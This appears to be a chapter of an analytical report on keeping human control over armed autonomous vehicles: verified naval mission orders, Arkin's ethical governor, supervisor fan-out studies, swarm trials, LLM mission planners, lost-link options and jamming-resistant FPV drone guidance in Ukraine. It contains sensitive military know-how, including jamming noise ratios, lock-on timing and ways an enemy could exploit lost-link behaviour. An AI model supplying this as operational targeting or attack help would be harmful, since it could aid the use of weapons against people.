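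The planner next writes the phases in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured vocabulary modelled on naval commands. It uses XML, a text format that both people and software can read. The 2013 version has twelve kinds of goal, including Search, Patrol, Rendezvous, Jam and Attack. Software rejects an order with a misspelt command or a number outside the permitted range. The vocabulary is deliberately small, so some goals don't quite match the tasks they are used for. For example, the group uses SampleEnvironment for identifying ships, which Brutzman and colleagues admit is awkward.

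An order can be grammatical and still make no sense. To catch such orders, software translates each one into the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines missions, goals, limits and vehicles, with rules about how they fit together. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and each outcome can lead to only one next goal. A vehicle must also be able to carry out every goal and detect every limit in its mission. I think this last rule is the most useful, because a craft can't follow an order to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels if it can't measure the distance.

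The planner then queries the translated orders. The reasoning software for this kind of vocabulary treats an unstated fact as unknown rather than false, so it may not flag a missing branch as an error. A query that lists every goal with its next phases shows the gap. Other queries can check whether the orders include a permission that the rules of engagement require.

Finally, the planner runs the mission in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves through water or air, and rewrites the orders if a flaw appears.

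Brutzman and colleagues also propose that commanders digitally sign the finished orders and keep a tamper-resistant log of every message. They imagine an enemy capturing a friendly craft, disabling its safety locks and sending it to attack a neutral ship, then blaming a "rogue robot". The log would show that no commander had issued the order.

### A sailor overboard

The simplest test mission is the sailor-overboard rescue. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, divide it into eight phases:

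1. Launch the craft.
2. Go directly to the sailor's best known location.
3. Search for the sailor and mark the position, if it is unknown or contact is intermittent.
4. Track the sailor until safe, without getting in the rescuers' way.
5. Go to the recovery point.
6. Halt and prepare for pickup (the final success state).
7. Halt and deploy a recovery beacon (the final failure state).
8. Halt and await further orders (the final exception state).

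The craft does its work in the first five phases, and the mission can end only in one of the last three. Even if it breaks down, the craft has an instruction to make itself easy to find.

The March 2020 briefing gives the branches for two goals in a slightly different version of the mission:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Travel to the area, searching on the way | Diagnose the fault | Diagnose the fault |
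| Travel to the area, searching on the way | Track the sailor | Search for the sailor adrift | Diagnose the fault |

The second row shows why the third outcome is useful. If the craft arrives without having seen the sailor, nothing is wrong with it, and it should begin a proper search. If it has broken a limit on the way, it should first find out why. With only two outcomes, the planner would have to send both cases to the same next phase or add a step to separate them.

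An officer who has never written code can read this table and object to it. For instance, the officer might ask whether a craft with a minor fault should stop looking for a drowning sailor while it runs diagnostics. The method doesn't settle that question, but it lets a person consider it before the launch.

### Checking every branch

The eight-phase mission has five working phases with three outcomes each, which makes 15 branches. If no branch leads back to an earlier phase, the craft enters each phase at most once, and the mission can unfold in no more than 3⁵ = 243 ways. A computer can go through all of them almost instantly, and an officer can read the 15 branches in one short sitting.

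The 2013 paper has a smaller example with two outcomes per goal. A robot submarine searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets another vehicle in area C and returns to base. If the first search fails, the submarine skips the sample, and if the sampling fails, it returns straight to base. This mission has 18 possible runs. To test one, the software announces each goal and a person types whether it succeeded.

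In one of the published test runs, the submarine searches area A, fails to get a sample, goes home and reports "Mission succeeded" without visiting area B or meeting the other vehicle. The software followed its orders, under which a safe return counts as success. The test can show an officer this outcome, but the officer has to notice that it might not be what the mission was for.

The group's first robot submarine, Phoenix, worked differently. Its designers assumed in the 1990s that they needed artificial intelligence to replace the submarine's captain. They gave Phoenix rules, facts and goals, and its software looked for a proof that some course of action would satisfy all the goals, then took the mission plan from that proof. Phoenix completed its missions at sea using this approach.

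Nobody could prove in general that the submarine's rules would keep working. They were written in predicate logic, which allows statements about "every" or "some" object. Logicians showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of such rules, whether a given conclusion follows. A hidden contradiction among the rules could also make the submarine behave unpredictably. A particular Phoenix mission might still have been simple enough to prove correct, but the designers had no method that would work for every mission.

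Its successor, Aries, ran missions with fixed branches in the early 2000s. The researchers checked every possible outcome and confirmed that they had programmed what they intended. Neither submarine had ethical limits programmed into it.

Loops complicate the check because a mission with a fixed number of branches can still unfold in an unlimited number of ways. A craft tracking a lifeboat, for example, has to keep reporting until something changes. Brutzman and colleagues therefore require every loop to have a stopping condition, such as low fuel, a deadline or a maximum number of repetitions. In 2020 they still had to write all these conditions precisely into the command language and automate exhaustive testing for every mission.

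A more serious limitation is that the check covers only the order of the phases, not the work inside them. A search routine may meet any combination of weather, seabed and traffic, and no one can test them all. If the routine gets stuck, it times out and the orders' failure branch applies, but no branch covers a routine that wrongly reports success.

### Four missions and four levels

The group wrote four test missions as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones. Each is harder than the one before, and Brutzman and colleagues use them to propose four levels at which the Navy could qualify an unmanned system:

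| Level | Test mission | What the system qualifies to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Save lives in close coordination with the commander |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifeboat tracking | Save lives far from the commander |
| 3. Advanced | Pirates attacking a merchant ship | Use lifesaving or lethal force over a long mission, with restraint |
| 4. Operational standard | Hospital ship with decoy signals | Do the same against an enemy who jams and deceives, with a person confirming identities and authorising lethal force |

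They compare the scheme to the qualification cards that sailors complete before standing a watch. The analogy is sensible, but a sailor's card lists what the sailor must demonstrate to an examiner, while the four levels so far describe kinds of mission. The group leaves the requirements to later work. Someone would still have to decide, for example, how many neutral ships a level 4 system may misidentify in a thousand encounters.

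The pirate mission has the most detailed orders. After finding the merchant ship, the craft checks what it is authorised to do. It photographs nearby boats, which means coming within range of the pirates' small arms, and sends back its identification of them. A person must confirm that identification before anyone can authorise lethal force. The next decision is whether to warn the pirates, which may provoke them. If the decision is to warn them, the craft uses a loudspeaker, lights, a siren, smoke and radio, and stays just out of small-arms range.

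The human commander still has the option of a warning shot. Once an attack begins, people watching can interrupt it. If the craft runs low on ammunition, the orders allow it either to hold some in reserve or to fight to the finish. Most of these choices are meant to be familiar to a patrol boat captain.

I worry about one drafting rule in these diagrams, which sends the craft to the same next phase after a failure as after a success unless the planner specifies otherwise. That is convenient for minor steps, such as sending a routine report, when the mission should continue either way. It would be dangerous for the step that confirms a boat's identity, because a planner who forgot the failure branch would have told the craft to continue as if someone had confirmed the boat was hostile.

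A query for missing branches might not catch this, because the default has already filled the gap. The separate requirement for authority to fire would still protect the boat. But a reviewer should see a list of every branch the planner left to the default. The simplest improvement would be to forbid defaults in any phase that can lead to an attack.

### The hospital ship

In the fourth mission, an enemy tries to make the Navy's own machines commit a war crime. The enemy secretly boards a hospital ship in a harbour or anchorage and fixes transmitters to its upper decks. From a safe distance, the enemy then switches on the transmitters, which imitate a warship's signals, and watches what the defenders do.

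Brutzman and McGhee set out two versions of the defence, which share the same first four steps. The defenders choose how strong a signal must be to count as a threat, then activate a robot swarm. The swarm receives signals above that threshold and moves towards their source.

In the first version, the swarm then attacks. Engineers call this pattern sense-decide-act. A thermostat works the same way, responding when a reading crosses a threshold. The swarm damages or sinks the hospital ship without the enemy having to fire.

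The second version follows US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, which has steps for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The group puts identification in the orienting step, where the machines compare the signals with other evidence and classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. The orders then call for a person to decide quickly whether the swarm should counterattack in port. No one authorises it, so the swarm doesn't attack. The defenders alert all their forces and start looking for the intruders. The same orders cover a real attack, in which a person authorises force and the swarm stops a terrorist boat.

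This shows that planners can write the need for human authority into orders that a machine can follow, and that such orders defeat this particular trick. It also suggests that planners could check the orders before launch for any route to an attack that doesn't require a human decision. Finding one such route in a real mission would justify much of the effort.

The result is much weaker evidence of how often supervision would save a real hospital ship. The group's decision rules determine the outcome, and the second version adds identification and human authority at the same time. Hospital ships are white with large red crosses, so in daylight a decent camera alone might have been enough.

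The scenario also tests only for a false alarm, so a defence that never fired would pass. Brutzman and colleagues mention an example of the opposite danger, the bombing of the American destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in October 2000. Suicide attackers approached in a small boat that looked harmless, and the ship's rules of engagement hampered its response. The explosion killed 17 sailors. A fair test would mix hospital ships with boats like the one that hit the *Cole*, and count both false alarms and missed threats.

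The supporting simulations were also at an early stage. By 2020 the researchers had run the eight-phase rescue interactively, with a person supplying the outcomes. They claimed simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions, but wrote in the same report that demonstrations of the full method were "now needed for all missions".

Raytheon funded the 2020 report, provided information about undersea weapons and helped with the scenarios, and more than thirty of its employees gave feedback. Raytheon makes missiles, so it has an interest in the conclusion that people can control armed unmanned systems. I don't think this casts much doubt on the logic, because the group published its orders and queries and anyone can check them. It is a stronger reason to have someone else design the field trials.

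### If the machine misidentifies the contact

Checked orders can guarantee that an identification step comes before an attack, but not that the identification is right. If the machine misidentifies a fishing boat as a pirate boat and reports success, every later phase will proceed as ordered on the basis of that error.

As a safeguard, Brutzman and colleagues point to the human confirmation that the pirate orders require. They also want the machine to compare several kinds of evidence so that it can't reach a conclusion from a false radio signal alone. They accept that machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) can help sort noisy sensor data, but they don't want it to judge whether an attack satisfies the law or the rules of engagement.

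How much this helps depends on what the person can see. In an invented example, a machine wrongly labels one neutral boat in 20 as hostile. If an officer has separate evidence and catches four of every five mistakes, one neutral boat in 100 ends up with a confirmed hostile label. If the officer sees only the label, the figure stays close to one in 20. The photographs in the pirate mission are therefore among its most important safeguards, because they let the officer see the boat as well as the machine's label.

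Confirmation also requires a working link. If a commander authorises force in advance, as may be necessary during Network Optional Warfare's long periods without communication, nobody can confirm the identity of a boat that appears later. So I think the group's answer is much stronger for missions with a live link than for the missions without one that motivated the method.

### Arkin's ethical governor

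Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already proposed a different design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His "ethical governor" is software that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons. When the control system proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against explicit constraints drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. It blocks any action that would break a prohibition or that the robot has no obligation to carry out.

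The governor also estimates the damage to civilians and civilian property. It searches for a weapon or firing position that would achieve the objective with less harm, and it withholds fire if it can't find an acceptable one. In one simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its constraints protected the site.

The naval group's design checks the whole mission before launch and then monitors limits during each phase, while Arkin's governor checks each shot as the opportunity arises, whatever plan led to it. The governor could therefore block an attack in a situation that no planner had anticipated, provided that one of its constraints applied and the sensors detected the relevant facts. But it has to calculate proportionality numerically, which the naval group leaves to a commander.

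Brutzman and colleagues objected in 2013 that Arkin's approach relied on artificial intelligence that didn't exist yet, including models of moral reasoning and a robotic version of guilt. This is a fair criticism of his larger programme, which aimed to produce machines that obey the law better than soldiers do. It is a less fair criticism of the governor, because the governor's prohibitions are explicit rules, much like the limits in the naval orders. The guilt mechanism, which would restrict a robot's weapons after it caused unexpected harm, is a separate component.

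An engineer could use both methods, so that a commander checks the mission before launch and a governor checks each shot. The governor's check would be most valuable when the link is down. However, both the orders and the governor depend on identifying the target correctly, so combining them would not remove that weakness.

### Work since 2021

The naval group continued with a 2021 project in which Brutzman and colleagues aimed to make mission evaluations repeatable, using the Navy's strategy for data from unmanned systems. An undated project plan by Brutzman and colleagues describes moving from simulation to field experiments, with student theses on missions such as escorting refugee boats. Repeatability is a sensible priority because laboratories that run the same orders on different craft and get different results need to know whether the orders, the software or sea conditions caused the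 difference.

In 2020, the group was trying to align its terms with a draft standard from the IEEE, the international engineering association. The IEEE published the standard in 2021 as IEEE 7007, a shared vocabulary for ethically driven robots. It defines terms for engineers and lawyers but doesn't prescribe how a robot should behave, so a weapon could use the vocabulary and still have terrible orders. Brutzman and colleagues also recommended building their method into the Navy's common software architecture for unmanned vessels, which would do more than the standard to get the method into use on those vessels.

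CNA (2022), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, took a less technical approach and wrote a risk checklist for autonomous systems. One item on it is whether anyone has verified that control of the system can't pass to someone else without authorisation from the accountable person. If an answer indicates higher risk, the decision-maker has to find an alternative, reduce the risk or decide whether to take responsibility for it. The checklist is for people, and software can't run it as a mission, but it covers decisions made during design and purchasing, long before an officer writes an order.

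Researchers have also started to connect structured missions to newer kinds of AI. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-layer system for inspecting ships' hulls. An operator types an instruction such as "inspect the port side of the hull", and a language model turns it into structured tasks. A behaviour tree, a branching plan that people can read and edit, is meant to manage the mission. In the bottom layer, an underwater vehicle learns by trial and error to follow another vehicle that the operator steers.

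They tested part of this with one real vehicle in a lake and a second in simulation. The ship's hull was virtual, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the test didn't model the difficulty of communicating through water. The follower kept its formation and avoided obstacles, but the results were qualitative, and the team left formal measurement for later. The language model worked in simulation.

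The behaviour tree wasn't finished, so the researchers set up the mission phases by hand. The Naval Postgraduate School's method would fit at the behaviour tree's layer. A language model could draft the orders, software could check the branches, and learned skills could carry out the individual phases, with a failure branch to follow if a skill failed. Brutzman and colleagues oppose using statistical AI to apply the rules of engagement, which this arrangement wouldn't require.

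A person would still need to read the draft orders carefully. If the operator asks for the port side and the language model writes "starboard", the orders may still have no missing branches or contradictions, so the software would approve them and the vehicle would inspect the wrong side of the ship.

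## How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor needs time to read orders carefully and to follow what each machine does after launch. People can solve only one complicated problem at a time, so a supervisor with several machines has to deal with them in turn while the others carry on alone or wait. Buying more craft or better radios does not give the supervisor more attention to divide. Beyond some number, an extra machine adds little because nobody is free to help when it has a problem. Researchers call that number the fan-out, the most machines one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting.

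### The fan-out formula

The usual formula comes from research on ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to unmanned aircraft:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

- Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it.
- Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time to understand the problem, decide what to do and send the instruction.

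Suppose a patrol craft can run for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each craft takes 30 seconds to help. While the first craft runs alone, the supervisor can help four others and get back to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

This supervisor has no free time, because each of the five craft takes 30 seconds out of every 150. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three craft would keep the supervisor busy 60 per cent of the time and four would do so 80 per cent, so three is a more sensible number than five.

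Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time, during which a machine needs help but isn't getting any:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each craft waits 30 seconds before the supervisor gets to it, the fan-out drops to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. A craft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the longer formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

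The result depends heavily on what counts as working acceptably. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers interpret a machine's tolerance of neglect in many ways, so fan-outs from different studies may not be comparable. The patrol craft might hold its course for 120 seconds but meet a new boat every 30 seconds. If working acceptably means that a person has looked at each boat before the craft approaches it, the same craft has a neglect time of 30 seconds and a fan-out of two.

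Experiments disagree about how many machines one person can supervise. Simulations before 2008 put the limit anywhere from one to 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early work by Olsen and Wood, in which volunteers sent simulated robots on a search and gained little from having more than about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended on the task, and the 2014 paper reports some tasks with no plateau.

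### When several machines need help at once

The worked example assumes that the craft need help one after another. If all five need it at the same time, the first gets it immediately and the fifth waits two minutes. The average wait is then 60 seconds, which would cut the fan-out to about two.

A low average workload doesn't prevent several machines from needing help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate multiplies measurements from single robots, and the paper cautions that such averages don't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help.

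Staggering the craft's need for an operator's attention is harder in combat. A planner can send craft to their targets at different times, but an enemy can jam the whole group or attack several together, so several will tend to need help at once. Pausing may also be unsafe, because an aircraft over an air-defence battery can't stop and wait for its operator as a laboratory robot can.

### Approving a strike or vetoing it

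Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people each supervised four armed aircraft. Nine of the twelve were officer trainees or serving officers, and none had operated unmanned aircraft on real missions. The aircraft flew planned routes to assigned targets, and the supervisor had to change the plans when threats or targets changed. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

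The researchers gave three people each of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule as text | The supervisor |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline | The supervisor |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The supervisor |
| Superactive | Drew the timeline and announced each action | The software, unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds |

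Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, happened because people failed to notice a problem. They left aircraft circling after forgetting to fire, or let them fly into a threat area. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for aircraft queueing behind one another.

Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent. The cut was smallest for the superactive version, so automatic firing helped, but people still lost track of their aircraft. The active version did badly in the harder session. Its users kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted busy periods, and they missed problems that had already arisen. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users weren't effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had. The ranking is tentative because only three people used each version, but the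 results are a reason not to assume that more advice from the software will free up attention.

The experiment measured delay but didn't report whether people vetoed the right strikes. This matters a great deal when choosing between approval and veto, because while the supervisor is busy, the weapon fires under veto but not under approval.

In a hypothetical example, four aircraft are ready to fire at the same moment, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to check each target. If each strike needs approval, the last decision comes after a minute, and some targets may have moved by then. If the strikes go ahead unless vetoed within 30 seconds, the supervisor has time to check only two targets, and the other two strikes go ahead unexamined. The veto system completes all four strikes in half the time, and it looks better by the fan-out formula because no aircraft has to wait for the supervisor.

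Supervisors also learn more when they must approve each shot than when they can only veto it. Approval requires at least a brief look at each target, although automation bias can make that look worthless. A supervisor with a veto may know only that the software's conditions for firing were met. In this experiment, the aircraft had to be armed, at the assigned target and within the scheduled time, so a bus parked beside the target would not have stopped the shot. The officers supervising the *Gettysburg* also had a veto, but the ship still fired the second missile.

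### One commander and a hundred robots

A supervisor can also assign tasks to a group of machines instead of to each one separately. The largest test of this was OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, at an army training town at Fort Campbell, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots through a mission to find and secure a target. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

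The commander rarely steered the vehicles. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander signaled the start of each phase. The commander could add a task by pointing at a building and ordering a search. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The commander could also choose specific vehicles, but this took longer and tended to raise the workload.

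Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Over 12 shifts, they classed 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3 per cent) as overload. Some periods were much worse. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible and was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Commanding vehicles in groups had made it easy to send them out, but keeping track of them was still hard.

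The 3 per cent figure is also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload. A fixed average can't rise when the display gets crowded, which could hide some overload. Stress probably raised other estimates by increasing the commander's heart and breathing rates.

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives the result as a general one. The details are narrower:

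- There were two commanders, who took turns. Both had helped to develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.
- The main trials used 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and simulated vehicles took the total past 100.
- The team's largest swarm, with 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, had both commanders working at once and dividing the town between them.
- Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and relayed messages.

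The demonstration was still impressive. The commanders kept working through shifts of up to three and a half hours, even though the wireless network kept failing and wind may have brought down some drones. It supports the claim that one trained person can direct a very large group of robots on a search.

It provides almost no evidence about supervising the use of force. Printed tags represented fighters, civilians and bombs. A robot identified each one by looking up the tag's code, and "neutralised" enemies by radio. Nobody had to judge from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel, the part of the job that would take a human supervisor the longest.

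### What supervisors know as the fleet grows

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what people lose track of. Six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre, using a headset that showed a miniature model of the site. Each pilot did three seven-minute runs, one each with five, ten and 15 drones, in varying order. Three times in each run, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

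| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Tripling the fleet multiplied total coverage by about 2.4. The site had only 532 points, so the larger fleet may have had too little work as well as too little supervision. By the usual measure of effectiveness, 15 drones were clearly best.

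Yet the pilots knew much less about the individual drones in larger fleets, and most of that drop came between five and ten drones. With five drones, a pilot had time to change routes and finish the small buildings first. With 15, pilots mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator." Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied widely, but their awareness of the mission held up better than their awareness of the individual drones.

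Fleets also change size as machines break down, get shot down or arrive as reinforcements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, though people tended to report more workload after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same. Jumps of eight or more had an effect, and sudden increases made people less accurate. Commanders might therefore do better to add machines a few at a time, although watching coloured dots is much simpler than supervising a mission.

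Better displays can recover some of the lost awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that people monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles rated their awareness higher with touch alerts than with visual ones alone, and reported no extra workload. Voice commands can also help when the supervisor's eyes are busy, but *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) warns that software must check the meaning of a spoken order before a machine carries it out.

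### Language models as go-betweens

Several recent systems use a language model to turn a supervisor's instruction into tasks for many machines, which should shorten interaction time. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports 94 per cent mission success and significantly lower mental workload, with the operator still making decisions. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) plans missions for up to five drones from one instruction, but its developers tested it without human participants, so its effect on supervisors is still unknown.

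*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested supervision on a much larger scale, with one operator supervising 40 simulated robots of five kinds during an emergency at a chemical plant. Formal rules fixed the permitted order of tasks, such as putting out a fire before rescuing the injured, and a language model proposed steps within those rules. This resembles the Naval Postgraduate School's approach of checking orders against a formal vocabulary, except that the software writes new plans during the mission. The system completed 96 per cent of its tasks, against 76 per cent for the best competing system, with 77 per cent fewer operator interventions and 49 per cent less physiological stress.

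Even so, the operator made 140 inputs in an 11-minute run, about one every five seconds. Many identified or verified things the robots had detected. Five seconds may be plenty to confirm that a camera has found a fire, but it would be very little time to decide whether a boat is hostile. A language model can write the orders faster than any officer, so judging what the machines have found becomes a larger share of the supervisor's work.

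### What a head count leaves out

All these methods let one person supervise more machines by delegating more to the software. Machines that fire automatically don't wait for approval, group tasks spare the supervisor from choosing individual vehicles, and a language model does much of the planning. This delegation is usually worthwhile in a search for a sailor overboard, where neglecting a drone wastes a few minutes of searching, but an armed craft may fire while its supervisor is attending to other machines.

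An officer who supervises four craft for an hour has an average of 15 minutes for each. With 100 craft, the average is 36 seconds. If the officer tasks the 100 craft in ten groups, each group gets an average of six minutes, but an officer looking at a group may not see what any one craft is about to hit.

Even these averages don't measure how closely anyone supervised the use of force. One officer might send out 100 unarmed scouts with a single order, then spend ten minutes examining the only armed craft's target before approving the strike. Another might have just four armed aircraft, which fire unless the officer vetoes a strike, and fail to review two strikes while examining a third. The first officer has about 25 times as many machines but far more control over the use of force. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator would have to record how many strikes a person examined before the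 weapon fired, how long each examination took, and what evidence the person could see.

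## Supervision when the link is jammed, silent or too slow

Even an officer with one armed craft and nothing else to watch can't examine its target if the link is down. An enemy may have jammed the radio, or a hill may block it. A commander may have ordered emission control, so the craft stays silent. Sometimes the link works, but an incoming missile will hit before anyone can answer a request. Advocates of autonomous weapons often cite these as one problem, although the remedies differ.

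### When the machine loses contact

Someone has to decide before launch what the machine will do if it can't reach its supervisor. Suppose the craft hunting pirates loses its link just as it finds a boat. It has roughly five options:

| What the craft does | Cost in effectiveness | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Abandons the mission | Small, if it can navigate home |
| Waits | Burns fuel, stays exposed and may lose the boat | Small while the fuel lasts |
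| Destroys itself | Loses the craft as well as the mission | Small, apart from the wreckage |
| Continues within set limits | Misses any target the limits exclude | Nobody can respond to events the limits didn't foresee |
| Attacks on its own judgement | Misses the fewest chances, if it identifies targets well | Nobody checks the target or can call off the attack |

Remotely flown aircraft that lose their link usually circle or fly a set route home, but this can fail. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, which flew on towards Tajikistan until an American fighter hit it with a missile. The Danish company Nordic Wing says its Raptor strike drone destroys itself in the air if it loses its radio link for a long time, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

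Continuing within limits doesn't have to include firing. The craft could keep following the pirates, record what its sensors detect and hold fire until the link comes back. Waiting often does little harm at sea, because a small boat may need an hour to get anywhere.

An enemy who learns how the craft responds to a lost link can exploit it. If the craft goes home whenever it loses contact, pirates can protect themselves with a cheap jammer. If it attacks on its own judgement, an enemy can wait until a fishing fleet is nearby and switch on the jammer, hoping the craft will kill the crews. Losing the link should therefore never give a machine more authority than it already had.

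It also matters whether the weapon needs a signal to stop or a signal to continue. If someone jams the radio, a weapon that attacks unless told to stop will attack, while one that needs new permission every ten minutes will hold fire, so the mission fails but the weapon stays under control. Engineers can build either kind, and both could accurately be labelled "human on the loop".

### The last few hundred metres

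The war in Ukraine has tested these choices more than any other. The typical weapon there is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone carrying explosives and a camera. The pilot wears video goggles and flies it into the target, so it needs one radio link for video and another for commands.

Both links are weakest when the pilot needs them most. As the drone descends, trees and buildings block the signal. If the target carries a jammer, the drone is also flying towards the source of the noise. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air the noise at the drone compares with the pilot's signal as follows:

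Noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a truck carrying a jammer, and the jammer and the pilot's transmitter have the same power. When the drone is halfway to the truck, the noise and the signal are equally strong. At 1 km from the truck, the noise is 81 times stronger than the signal, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger. Radios can resist some of this by changing frequency and filtering out noise, but the last stretch is still the hardest. A drone doing 90 km/h takes 12 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A truck at 36 km/h moves 120 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight on will miss.

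Onboard guidance takes over for this stretch. The pilot marks the truck on screen while the video is still clear, and software finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. Trench Art reports that Ukraine adopted this guidance on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) describes AI-enabled mid-range drones attacking supplies behind the front.

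A person has still picked the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, but the pilot can't change their mind after the software locks on. If it locks on at 300 metres, nobody can abort for the last 12 seconds. At 2 km, nobody can abort for the last 80 seconds, which is long enough for the truck to drive into a village. A longer lock range defeats more jammers but leaves more time between the pilot's decision and the impact.

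American makers divide the work in a similar way. In a live-fire test in Florida, one soldier assigned three targets and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation and final guidance, according to the drone software company Auterion's account in Defense and Munitions.

Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem while keeping the pilot in control. The drone unreels a hair-thin cable behind it, which carries the video and commands, so a radio jammer has no effect. The pilot can see the target until impact and turn away at the last moment. The drone also gives off no radio signal for an enemy to detect. However, the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives. The cable can also snag or break, and it limits the range, commonly to between 10 and 20 km. Both armies have bought these drones in large numbers despite the drawbacks.

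### How much onboard guidance helps

The best-described count comes from Jakub Jajcay, who served with Ukrainian forces for six months in 2024 and 2025. He wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 per cent of his drone team's flights hit the intended target and exploded. When he included requests that the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. By those figures, the team launched for only about half to 70 per cent of the requests it received. Jajcay was not selling drones, but his figures cover only one team.

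Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, give a wider estimate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). They found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, provides the figures that supporters of onboard guidance like best. It puts the success rate of engagements at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and around 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would use nearly seven drones per hit under manual control and between one and two with autonomous navigation.

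A gain of that size would change the war, so it deserves some suspicion. It is an estimate, not a trial result, and the Ukrainian officials and developers who know these systems best also want orders and funding for them. An older forecast has the same problem. GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* reported that Max Makarchuk, whose job at the Ukrainian state's defence-technology body was to promote the technology, put the hit rate at 30 to 50 per cent and forecast 80 per cent with AI.

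The baseline success rate for manual control also varies, from 10 to 20 per cent in one account to 43 per cent in another, largely because people count different things. An evaluator could settle much of this by randomly assigning guided and unguided drones to the same crews, against the same jammers, and counting every request, launch and hit. It is reasonable to believe that guidance helps a lot under jamming, but no one can say by how much with any confidence until such a trial is published.

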